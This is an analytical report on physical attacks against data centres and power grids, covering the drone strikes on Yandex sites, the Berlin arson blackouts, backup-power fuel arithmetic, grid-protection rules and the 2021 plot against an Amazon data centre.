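Sberbank appeared to suffer no disruption, perhaps because few live services ran at its Balakovo site. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, and the supercomputer planned for it was not due to start until 2027. If few live services ran there, customers would not have noticed even heavy damage. That explanation is simpler than the one offered by some Russian commentators, who took the lack of disruption as proof that the state-controlled bank protected its data centres better than Yandex did. The lack of disruption is also in dispute, since LB.ua mentions problems with GigaChat, Sberbank's AI model.

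### Where the supercomputers stood, and whether they survived

According to an announcement by Yandex, two of its three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Kaluga, the largest of the three damaged data centres, had none. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) and UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* give the same locations, although the UA.News article swaps the dates of the Sasovo and Kaluga strikes.

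For more than two weeks, it was unclear whether the three supercomputers had survived. On the day of the first strike, Yandex could not say whether it would be able to restore the equipment at Sasovo. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire that the machines there had probably not survived, and the Russian science publication T-Invariant thought that all three might be out of service. By 14 October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers. On 26 October, Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, but it gave no date for restarting them.

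Yandex's account is plausible because the machines took up so little of the sites. The specifications in Yandex's *Supercomputers*, ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) allow a rough comparison:

| Machine | Site | Nvidia A100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 1,592 | 583 kW |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 1,096 | 323 kW |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 1,088 | 330 kW |
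| Total | | 3,776 | 1,236 kW |

The two machines at Sasovo together drew about 0.9 megawatts at a 12-megawatt site, so a fire could have shut down the whole building without reaching them. But Yandex had reason to reassure people, because it was due to present its results to investors three days later. Smoke and water can also cause faults that appear only after a server has been running for a while, so a successful restart would be better evidence of the machines' condition than an announcement.

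These figures also mean that Sasovo was probably not an AI data centre in the strict sense, because most of its power went to other things. Yandex may have more accelerators than those in the three famous machines. Valery Stromov, who runs its voice-assistant business, told Forbes in September that the company automatically switched servers from answering users' requests by day to training models at night, when traffic fell.

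Even undamaged machines do no work while they are in transit, and off-site checkpoints cannot prevent that loss of computing time. If the Sasovo machines stopped on 8 October and Galushkin on 11 October, and all three were still off on 26 October, Yandex had lost about 1.55 million GPU-hours (2,688 × 18 × 24 plus 1,088 × 15 × 24). This assumes that every chip would otherwise have been busy.

### Why the chips are harder to replace than the service

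A taxi app or an email service can run on ordinary servers, which many companies make and many data centres already have. Yandex could therefore move these services to its other buildings or to rival clouds. Training a large model is harder to move because it needs thousands of accelerators with fast links between them, which few operators in Russia have.

American export controls and sanctions make the chips hard to buy. Russia cannot legally buy even Nvidia's A100 directly, although the chip dates from 2020 and Nvidia has since replaced it with faster models. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet expert, told Reuters that equipment still arrives by indirect routes, but at a high cost and only after the buyer finds a seller who is not afraid of sanctions. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, had said in September that difficulty buying modern accelerators was hurting both his company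 and Yandex.

Chinese chips are the obvious alternative to Nvidia's, and Sberbank is in talks to buy some. But most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, so a developer who switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest software. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin called Nvidia's monopoly on CUDA an even greater problem than the supply of hardware.

An industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, so money would not solve the problem quickly. A representative of Fplus, a Russian electronics maker, called it "utopia" to expect a large order to arrive before the end of the year. The representative was speaking about data-centre equipment in general, and accelerators probably take even longer to obtain.

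Spare capacity within Russia was scarce too. Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026) reports that the market already had 150 to 200 megawatts of unmet demand. Yandex lost somewhere between 52 and about 100 megawatts, or roughly 3 to 6 percent of Russia's total of 1.8 gigawatts. The two sites that stopped completely were rated at 52 megawatts together (12 + 40). The strike disabled only part of the third site, Kaluga, where the grid operator had approved a maximum of 49. Kommersant puts the loss higher, at about 115 megawatts, because it counts all of Kaluga at its design figure of 63.

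President Vladimir Putin responded with a decree that orders private data centres to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services. TechRadar reports that operators have 10 days to set the capacity aside and may keep using it until a government body asks for it. They must then hand it over within 24 hours.

The decree reallocates existing spare capacity without adding more. Kommersant's sources estimate that customers already use nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources, so the reserve would take up roughly all the remaining capacity. An operator could have to give up its spare capacity just when it needs it to survive a failure. The reserve is also a poor substitute for a training cluster, because a tenth of the capacity in each of many buildings can host websites but cannot easily work as one machine.

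The damage matters more for Russia than for the worldwide development of AI. The three machines together held fewer than 4,000 chips, compared with 100,000 in the cluster on which Salpekar and colleagues worked. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are up to nine months behind the leaders in the United States and China, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of three to five years. Because Russia is so short of chips, each one it loses matters more, and it may find it harder to catch up afterwards.

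### MiroHost's capacity abroad

On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. According to a Scientific American article by Chris Stokel-Walker, which Interfax-Ukraine (2026) published in Ukrainian, the company's staff were in a shelter elsewhere when the building was hit. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says this roughly doubled the company's available capacity.

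Yandex also had spare capacity, but its five large data centres were all in Russia. To keep running after losing k of n equal sites, an operator needs n / (n − k) times the capacity that its normal load requires. With five equal sites, Yandex would have needed 1.25 times that capacity to survive one loss and 2.5 times to survive three, and a fourth would still have overloaded it. MiroHost, by contrast, could in principle survive the loss of all its Ukrainian sites by doubling its capacity.

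Distance and borders gave MiroHost's reserve much of its protection. Russia would have had to attack a NATO country to destroy it, which is a far larger decision than sending more drones to Kyiv. Yandex had no such protection, because Ukraine had already accepted the political consequences of striking inside Russia when it hit the first site.

The comparison is a little unfair to Yandex. MiroHost rents out web hosting, which is easy to move, and it lost one building, while Yandex lost three. MiroHost also reported its success rate itself. Yandex could not have just copied the plan, because sanctions limit where a Russian company can rent accelerators, and few governments would welcome it. Since the strikes, Russian companies have been looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and TechRadar reports that some have begun moving work there.

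Ukraine as a whole has the same advantage as MiroHost. Jon Martindale points out in Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* that many Ukrainian services run on Amazon's cloud and can move to another country. Many companies elsewhere could do this but don't. Madory says customers often ignore the options cloud providers already offer for spreading work across regions, because of the cost and technical difficulty.

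### What each defence can stop

Most security standards for data centres deal with intruders rather than attacks from the air. Olshansky notes that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone.

Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggests putting protective screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units. Overhead nets or screens can also make equipment harder to locate from the air. These measures are cheap and quick to add, and they may stop fragments or a small drone, but they probably do little against a large drone with a heavy warhead. They also leave the building itself visible. Yandex blurred the satellite images of its data centres on its own maps, but their locations had been public for years.

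**Blast protection.** Stronger walls can shield servers, cooling and power equipment from blast and flying fragments. They help most when a drone misses or when air defences bring it down nearby. The governor of the Leningrad region said that defenders had shot down 145 drones on the night of the VK strike, and falling debris still damaged homes and more than 50 cars. Thicker walls would have reduced damage of that kind. They protect much less against a direct hit, and if they cover the server hall but not the transformers, a strike on the transformers can still cut the site's power.

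Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn a site of approaching aircraft but cannot stop them. If radar detects a drone 30 kilometres away flying at 180 kilometres an hour, the site has ten minutes. People can reach shelter, but a last checkpoint may not be copied off site, since even the fifteen-minute transfer assumed earlier would be too slow. Radio sensors also miss some newer drones, which do not transmit control signals.

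A jammer drowns out the radio signals that a drone uses to navigate or receive commands. This can make a drone miss its target, but it won't stop one that needs no outside signal. Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications, and a drone that is shot down can hurt people or damage property when it falls. Aviation law therefore generally forbids private operators to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, so a company may be able to buy the equipment but not be allowed to use it.

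**Dispersal.** Spreading work over several sites is the only measure here that helps after a building is destroyed, though it doesn't stop a strike. Building new sites is also slow. *Российские ЦОДы защитят от атак дронов* (2026) reports that people in the Russian industry expect additional infrastructure to take 6 to 12 months.

Burying a data centre under rock and concrete can protect its chips and data from attacks that would wreck an ordinary building. Olshansky thinks real protection would mean going deep underground, which he considers unrealistic for a commercial data centre, but Ukraine's digital minister has said the country is moving digital infrastructure underground. This may be reasonable for a small store of government records, but a large AI site would still depend on power and cooling from the surface.

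### Russia's three categories of site

In late October Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that combine most of these measures. They apply to existing and planned data centres, whoever owns them. Vesti.ru's *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз* gives the definitions:

- **K1** covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more. The ministry prefers these to be underground or in bunkers.
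- **K2** covers sites behind economically or socially important systems, regional or industry-wide, where the disruption could last four hours or more. Solid buildings above ground are acceptable.
- **K3** covers corporate data centres whose loss would badly hurt particular organisations without wider consequences for the state. Ordinary buildings are acceptable.

Planners would also consider how far a site is from the national border, airfields, energy facilities and major transport hubs, according to *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). Operators would coordinate with the defence ministry, the national guard and the emergency services through a single situation centre. This coordination could solve part of the legal problem with jamming, if the authorities permit jamming or operate the equipment themselves.

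The categories rank sites by how soon their loss would disrupt the state or the economy, which suits payment systems and government databases but is a poor fit for AI training. If a training cluster burned down, people outside the company might not notice for weeks, yet replacing its chips could take far longer than restoring a payment system. Under the published definitions, a building full of hard-to-replace accelerators could end up in K3, the category with the weakest protection.

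Industry estimates put the extra cost at 5 to 10 percent. In TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026), Roman Chustuzian of the investment company KAMA FLOW argues that this is negligible compared with losing 87 percent of a site's value and months of work. His comparison does not account for how likely an attack is.

Operators have another reason to act, because a decree that Putin issued in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. An unnamed source in the data-centre market told Kommersant that some operators were already buying anti-drone equipment before the ministry finished its recommendations. The source said that the requirements were vague and that each operator was doing what it understood and could afford.

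### Whether the data centres were lawful targets

The law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim equally, as Just Security notes in its analysis of the Gulf strikes. Russia started the war and bombed Ukrainian data centres first, but neither fact determines which buildings Ukraine may lawfully attack.

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Kubo Mačák, an expert in this area of law, says uses such as storing military intelligence and running military AI tools could qualify, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a Politico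 article.

*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre with both military and civilian customers can meet the definition of a military objective. The attacker must still take feasible precautions and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules matter at Balakovo because the data centre is close to a nuclear power plant, though nobody reported damage to the plant.

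A senior research fellow at RUSI told Politico that the Yandex strikes probably broke the law and set a dangerous precedent. According to Ukrainian accounts, however, Russian data centres are used to coordinate military supplies, process intelligence and carry communications. If the three Yandex sites were used in these ways, that could satisfy the first test. But LB.ua makes the claim about Russian data centres in general and offers no evidence about those three.

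Lawyers apply the test to each object separately, so general claims are not enough. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that the warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer attacked by Ukraine, are not all military objectives just because they have the same owner. By the same reasoning, military work at Kaluga would not justify a strike on Vladimir.

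Another argument is that Yandex helps pay for the war by supporting the Russian economy. The United States accepts that some "war-sustaining" economic targets are lawful, but many other states and lawyers reject this view because it could cover almost any large business. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* warns that outsiders can seldom judge a strike from press reports because they lack the information the attacker had.

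The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool factory that supplies defence companies and has been under British sanctions since 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says the intended target could have been the factory, the data centre or both. If Ukraine was aiming at the factory, the legal questions would be whether the factory was a military objective and whether the expected damage to the data centre was excessive. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days make it less likely that the data centre was hit by accident, because reports mention no such factory beside either site.

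Some supporters of the strikes cited another benefit, a drop in pro-Russian bots on the social network X. Users noticed the drop after the attacks, and Zelensky suggested that the strikes had caused it. LB.ua reports that Ukrainian analysts also saw less coordinated activity. But Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found that many bots had moved to other hosts, and Martindale says that a widely shared chart of the decline contained clear errors. In any case, Mačák says that hosting bots or propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target.

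The same tests apply to Russia's strikes. Its defence ministry at least named a military use for most of the Ukrainian sites on CNews' list, which is the right kind of claim, but a warring government's statement about its own target is weak evidence. An AI server's use may also change from one hour to the next. A server that answers shoppers' questions by day and trains a model at night could do military work in between, and nobody could tell from outside the building. Yandex has records of what its servers were doing. When asked about the strikes, Zelensky said he could not share all the details.

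## Arson against Berlin's power supply, 2025 and 2026

Arsonists blacked out parts of Berlin twice in four months. The first fire, on 9 September 2025, cut power to about 50,000 homes and businesses in the south-east of the city, some of them for 60 hours. The second, on 3 January 2026, cut power to about 45,400 households in the south-west, many for more than four days in freezing weather. These attacks on the public grid did not require military forces, unlike the drone strikes in Russia and the Gulf. No public account confirms that either blackout stopped a commercial data centre, but the people who claimed responsibility for the January attack gave AI's demand for electricity as one of their reasons.

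### From the fires to the last reconnection

The September blackout began at 5.09 am, after a fire at two pylons, according to *on the power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025), a notice from the city's grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin. Engineers rerouted power, and by 8 pm the next day only 13,700 customers were still without it. Stromnetz Berlin's *4. Update* (2025) reports that a temporary line then failed. The last customers got their power back on the afternoon of 11 September through another temporary connection. *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025) says that the permanent repairs were still to come. One estimate puts the damage at up to €70 million.

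The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Krisenmanagement des Senats bei Stromausfall II* (2026), a set of government answers published by the state parliament, gives the fullest timeline for January. Several lines that supplied substations failed between 5.44 and 6.26 am on 3 January. The city first estimated that the blackout affected about 106,000 people. Nearly everyone had power again by 2.10 pm on 7 January, about 104 hours after the first failure. Going by the published counts, about 20,000 households were still without power that morning. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power will gradually be restored for everyone in the coming hours* (2026) describes the temporary line they were waiting for.

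Much of Berlin's network follows the n−1 principle, under which an area keeps its supply if one component fails, as the grid operator explained in another reply to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. N+1 redundancy inside a data centre works the same way, and neither guarantees supply when one event disables several components. The January fire caused such a common-cause failure by disabling several lines together. Two grid connections give a data centre much less protection than its operator expects if both depend on the same stretch of the network.

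### What the claims said about technology and AI

An online letter signed "some anarchists" claimed responsibility for the September fire and named the technology park in Adlershof as the target, according to Particle News' *Arson on Berlin power masts leaves tens of thousands without electricity*. Most of the customers who lost power were homes and ordinary businesses outside the park.

The January letter was more explicit about AI. In it, a group calling itself Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) objected to the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. It also mentioned data centres, as BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026) reports. But the group described its target as "the fossil fuel economy", according to DW's *German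 prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026), so AI was one grievance among several.

The attack was a poor way to stop AI, because data centres, unlike most homes, have generators. Data-centre operators should still plan for a blackout like this, because an attacker angry about AI may find the grid easier to reach than a guarded building.

A smaller fire in October 2026 came closer to its stated target. It cut off 19 businesses in a commercial park in the Marzahn district, and generators were supplying them from 9 am, according to *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026). A previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns (Children of Wrath), claimed the attack. The group named three technology firms and accused them of making products with both civilian and military uses.

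### What investigators have established

Federal prosecutors took over the January case three days after the fire. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), the government lists the suspected crimes, which include membership of a terrorist organisation, arson and anti-constitutional sabotage. Prosecutors suspected members of a Volcano Group but were also considering other culprits.

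The name doesn't identify one stable organisation. People using it have claimed attacks since 2011, including one in 2024 on the power supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin. Tesla says that attack cost it several hundred million euros. After the January attack, a second letter rejected speculation about Russian involvement, and another group with the same name publicly distanced itself from the fire. In their questions to the government, members of parliament wrote that the security authorities had judged the first letter authentic. The government answered more cautiously because prosecutors were still examining who had written the letters.

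Germany offered a €1 million reward for information on the culprits (The Local, *Berlin offers 1 million euro reward for information on blackout culprits*, 2026). By mid-July, federal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough, according to *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (Koch-Klaucke, 2026). Four days later, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) cited a Welt am Sonntag report that the police had identified suspects. The report gave no details about them.

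In the September case, investigators suspect four people aged 28 to 36 and searched 17 homes and other premises in March. The suspects are challenging the seizure of their phones and other devices in court. Mandurino reports that prosecutors may be unable to use the devices as evidence if the challenge succeeds.

Past cases suggest that prosecution will not quickly deter such attacks. In the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung durch die „Vulkangruppe“* (2026), Berlin's justice department listed only one related case that had led to charges, and it ended in an acquittal that the prosecutors had requested.

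### Whether a data centre lost service

Official figures give the number of businesses that lost power but not their names. A data centre whose generators worked would have had little reason to announce the outage, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no data centre lost grid power.

The known effects on computing were at research institutions. Institutes in Adlershof lost their telephones and email in September. According to Forschungsverbund Berlin's *Blackout* (2025), all their buildings had power by 9.30 am on 12 September, but staff needed the rest of the day to restart the digital systems. At the nearby university campus, emergency power kept the fire and burglar alarms working, but the buildings stayed locked. Technicians had to check each building before people could go back to work, according to HU Berlin's *Power failure* (2025).

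Freie Universität Berlin (2026) had the same problem in January, when it expected to reconnect its buildings on the 8th but keep some closed until the following Tuesday. A business can therefore lose several more days after the grid operator declares the outage over.

### How a data centre runs without the grid

When the grid fails, the UPS usually has only enough energy to last a few minutes while the diesel generators start. The engines come up to speed and match one another's voltage and timing. The controls then connect the site's equipment in blocks, because a large sudden load could stall the engines. This normally takes no more than a minute or two, so a five-minute UPS leaves time for a second attempt if a generator fails to start.

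Chillers may need several minutes to restart after a power cut, so many operators keep the pumps on UPS power or store chilled water to maintain cooling in the meantime.

Each generator usually draws fuel from a small tank nearby, which pumps refill from larger tanks on the site. Staff watch the fuel level, look for blocked filters and order deliveries well before the tanks are empty. When grid power returns, they wait until it is stable, move the load back in stages, recharge the batteries and refill the tanks. Until the batteries and tanks are full, the site has less protection against a second outage.

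Before Stromnetz Berlin could reconnect the last customers in January, it had to cut power for about 15 minutes to some customers who already had it. A data centre among them that had just returned to the grid would have needed its UPS and generators again.

Long outages also expose faults that short tests miss. In January, construction work at a fire station overloaded its generator, leaving the station without computer communications or heating for about two hours. A police station's generator broke down at about 8.30 pm, and a replacement was not running until 2 am. Both cases are in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026).

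A large site is likely to have breakdowns because it has so many generators. If it needs 40, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, it should expect about two failures in 48 hours and four in 104 hours. A site with two spares would probably get through the shorter outage, but in the longer one its mechanics would have to repair generators faster than they broke down.

### Fuel for a 100-megawatt site

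Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts in total, including cooling. Five minutes on batteries takes

100 MW × 5/60 h ≈ 8.3 MWh.

If its generators burn 0.27 litres of diesel for each kilowatt-hour, 48 hours at full load takes

100,000 kW × 48 h × 0.27 L/kWh ≈ 1.3 million litres.

That is 27,000 litres an hour. Two days' fuel would not have been enough for the worst-affected customers in either Berlin blackout.

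| Blackout | Longest outage | Diesel needed | Shortfall with 48 hours' fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 60 hours | 1.62 million litres | 0.32 million litres |
| January 2026 | About 104 hours | 2.81 million litres | 1.51 million litres |

Making up the January shortfall would take about 50 road tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. A tanker would have to arrive every 67 minutes if deliveries began only when the tanks were empty, but one every two hours would be enough if they began in the first hour. The operator should therefore order fuel before it knows how long the outage will last.

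A data centre running on backup generators would have to compete for fuel with other users. Berlin mainly asked for outside help with generators, fuel logistics and supplies, and its fire service had to check four hospitals, two clinics and 74 care facilities. Germany's civil protection agency, the Technisches Hilfswerk (THW), sent 1,023 people and ran 22 emergency generators in the area. THW generators produce at most 200 kilovolt-amperes each, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need at least 500 of them. No public agency could lend that much capacity, and few would give an AI company priority over a hospital.

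The blackout was local, which would have made fuel deliveries easier. Most of Berlin still had power, so depots outside the area could operate and tankers could drive in. A regional blackout could stop the depots' pumps too, and a delivery contract might then be of little use.

An operator can also make its fuel last longer by using less power. To make 48 hours of fuel last 104 hours, it would have to cut its average load to about 46 percent. It could save a checkpoint, pause training and use the remaining power for inference, so that users would notice little.

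A large data centre could wait longer than its neighbours for grid power to return. Stromnetz Berlin's *Following the arson attack in Lichterfelde power supply restored to more households* reports that in January the company asked reconnected households not to run washing machines or charge electric cars at home. If an average household draws 0.4 kilowatts, the 45,400 affected homes normally used about 18 megawatts. A 100-megawatt data centre would need more than five times as much. A temporary line that can supply a residential district might not have enough capacity for the data centre, so restoring its grid power may take longer than 104 hours.

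### Virginia, July 2024: when the backup systems strain the grid

When many data centres switch to backup power at once, they protect themselves but can cause trouble for everyone else. This happened on 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, later published a review of the incident.

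A fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in under 90 seconds, as automatic equipment tried to put the line back into service. Each dip was too short to matter much to most customers, but the controls at many data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone switched the site back by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, as much as fifteen sites of the size in the example above, although the utility had not disconnected any data centres.

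Power stations were producing more electricity than customers were using, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose. Operators had to adjust equipment to lower the voltage. The grid kept running, but NERC warned that larger losses of demand could be harder to manage as data centres grow.

An attack on a power line can cause voltage dips too. If nearby data centres all disconnect in response, grid operators face a sudden surplus of power while they are still working out what the attackers have damaged. If the sites all reconnect at once, the operators face a sudden shortage. The data centres also burn fuel they may need later, even though the grid could have supplied them throughout.

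Better coordination would avoid much of this. A UPS can carry servers through several short dips without moving the whole site to generators, and operators can agree to reconnect in stages. But riding through dips works the batteries harder and keeps the servers connected to a grid that may be about to fail. An owner who considers only its own equipment will therefore tend to disconnect too early, which is a good reason for grid rules to set a minimum standard.

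### Metcalf, CIP-014 and Germany's critical-infrastructure law

An attack in California led to American rules on physically protecting the grid. In April 2013, gunfire disabled 17 large transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but the repairs took nearly a month and cost more than $15 million. Police have never announced an arrest.

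In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told NERC to write a physical security standard, and that November it approved the result, CIP-014. Transmission owners must identify the substations whose loss could make the grid unstable, split it up uncontrollably or set off a chain of failures. They must then assess the threats to each one and write a security plan. Outside reviewers check the list and the plans. The standard does not prescribe particular walls, cameras or guards.

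CIP-014 is meant to protect the wider grid, and an attack can cut off local customers without threatening it. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for days. Regulators asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites, and in 2023 NERC concluded that its criteria were adequate. An attack on a US substation that CIP-014 does not cover could therefore cause a blackout on Berlin's scale. A data centre's owner should ask the utility whether the substation serving the site is covered, rather than assume it is because the site is valuable.

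Germany took a broader approach with its critical-infrastructure law, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, which sets the first federal minimum requirements for physical protection across sectors. The cabinet approved the draft on 10 September 2025, while thousands of Berliners were still without power, and the Bundestag passed it on 29 January 2026. The timing is partly coincidental, since the law implements an EU directive from 2022.

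According to the Deutscher Bundestag, operators must analyse their risks and their dependence on one another, and report serious disruptions. They must also take measures to prevent failures and to keep working or recover quickly when one happens. For a grid operator, preparing to recover may matter more than building fences. Guards cannot watch every kilometre of cable, but spare parts and prepared routes for temporary lines can shorten an outage.

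The law may do less for data centres directly. The EU directive counts them as digital infrastructure, a sector it exempts from its main resilience duties. It leaves those duties to NIS2, a separate cybersecurity directive that also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems. German data centres will probably benefit from the new law mainly through better protection of their electricity suppliers.

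### Whether on-site generation solves the problem

Some AI companies now generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. A data centre with its own power station could have kept running through either Berlin blackout, but it would still have depended on outside infrastructure, because gas normally arrives by pipeline.

Gas is also much harder to store than diesel. A 100-megawatt plant running at 40 percent efficiency burns about 600,000 cubic metres of gas a day, measured at normal pressure. The same site would need about 650 cubic metres of diesel a day, which fits in ordinary tanks. If the pipeline fails, a gas plant without a second fuel has to stop almost at once. Some turbines can switch to stored diesel, and how long the site can run then depends on how much is in its tanks.

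Gas and electricity supplies can also fail together. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that produced and moved gas, and the resulting gas shortage forced power stations to cut output. A data centre with its own gas-fired plant could lose both that plant and its grid connection for the same reason.

Large batteries need no fuel deliveries, but running the 100-megawatt site for 104 hours would take 10,400 megawatt-hours of storage, more than a thousand times the capacity of the UPS in the example. Batteries can also catch fire, as they did at the data centre in Daejeon. An on-site power station gives an intruder another target, although attackers may choose the data centre itself anyway, as in the 2021 plot against an Amazon site in Virginia.

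On-site generation is most useful alongside a grid connection. Either source can supply the data centre if the other fails, and the diesel generators are needed only if both do. The owner has to pay for all three, and must make sure the gas supply does not depend on the same part of the electricity grid as the data centre.

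## The 2021 plot to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls, Texas, who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia. He hoped this would destroy about 70 percent of the internet. The FBI had supplied the explosives he collected, which were fake, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Unlike the people who set fire to Berlin's power lines, Pendley planned to attack the data centre itself. His quarrel was with the US government, and nothing the Justice Department published about him mentions AI. Since then, mostly in 2025 and 2026, others have trespassed on data-centre sites, tried to damage them, and threatened or attacked people connected with them.

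### How a forum post led to an arrest

The case began on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, when a member of the public contacted the FBI about posts on MyMilitia.com, a forum for organising militia groups. A user called Dionysus had written that he was planning a "little experiment" that could be dangerous. When another user asked what outcome he wanted, he answered "death". According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*, an informant gave the FBI the user's email address, which belonged to Pendley.

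In late January Pendley began exchanging encrypted messages with another informant and described his plan. In late February he sent a list of possible targets and made the remark about the internet. (The department's first account dates the remark to late January, but its later accounts rest on what Pendley admitted in his plea.) The informant offered to help him get explosives and, on 31 March, introduced him to a supposed supplier who worked for the FBI. On 8 April, ninety days after the tip, the supplier gave him inert devices, and agents arrested him after he had loaded them into his car.

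Pendley told the undercover employee that he wanted to attack servers he believed the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used. He hoped to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would persuade Americans to act against what he saw as a dictatorship, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. Backup servers elsewhere could have limited the outage, but an explosion might have provoked that reaction even if every website had stayed up.

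On 9 June he pleaded guilty to maliciously attempting to destroy a building with an explosive, which carried a sentence of 5 to 20 years. He received 10 years on 1 October, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. He had also claimed to have been at the Capitol on 6 January with a rifle in his car, but NBC DFW reports that he faced no charges over those events.

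All this is good evidence of Pendley's intent, but much weaker evidence that he could have carried out the bombing. He had drawn a map and worked out how to disguise his car, but the only explosives supplier he is known to have met worked for the FBI. Nobody knows whether he would have found a real one. The plot also didn't test the data centre's fences or guards, because he never attempted the attack.

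He was also easier to detect than a lone attacker has to be, because he had announced himself on a public forum. Police mostly catch plotters who talk, so a list of foiled plots will make lone attackers look more talkative than they are.

### What the loss of one building would have done

Pendley's figure of 70 percent probably came from officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, who have long claimed that about 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passes through the county. The claim is doubtful, and even if it were true, it would describe all the county's data centres together. If a hundred buildings shared that traffic equally, each would carry 0.7 percent of the world's total. If one of them failed, internet routers would soon redirect much of its traffic along other paths.

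Amazon also divides its northern Virginia region into several availability zones, so losing one building would have disabled one zone at most. The first Iranian strike in the UAE had roughly this effect, and Amazon's other two zones there kept running. Pendley could have killed people who worked in the building and cut off customers who kept everything there, but most internet users would probably have noticed no more than a few broken websites.

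His belief had some basis, though, because many companies depend on that region. In October 2025 a software fault there disrupted well-known apps and websites around the world for much of a day. The fault made Amazon's DynamoDB database service unreachable across the region. Having separate buildings is a good defence against one man with a bomb, but it did not help in this case because the buildings all shared the faulty software.

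### Protest and trespass

Most opposition to data centres is lawful. In Amsterdam's Zuidoost district, where the council wants to build 8,000 homes, residents are campaigning against a data centre planned by the American company Equinix. One of them, Dylan Bakker, told the broadcaster NOS that it would bring "zero benefits for the neighbourhood", according to DutchNews.nl (2026). CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* reports that more than 1,000 people gathered in Milan in October 2026 to demand a moratorium on new projects and a national strategy for the industry. In Imperial, California, the city government has gone to court over a planned AI data centre.

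Some protesters break the law without trying to destroy anything. In August 2025 members of Geef Tegengas (Push Back), a Dutch direct-action group, climbed onto the roof of a Microsoft data centre near Middenmeer, lit flares and blocked an entrance. Common Dreams' *Protesters Target Dutch Microsoft Data Center for 'Genocidal Collaboration' With IDF* (2025) attributes the protest to recent news reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit kept 11,500 terabytes of data, including recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. The group demanded that Microsoft remove the data. Microsoft said that its chief executive had not known what kind of data the unit was storing.

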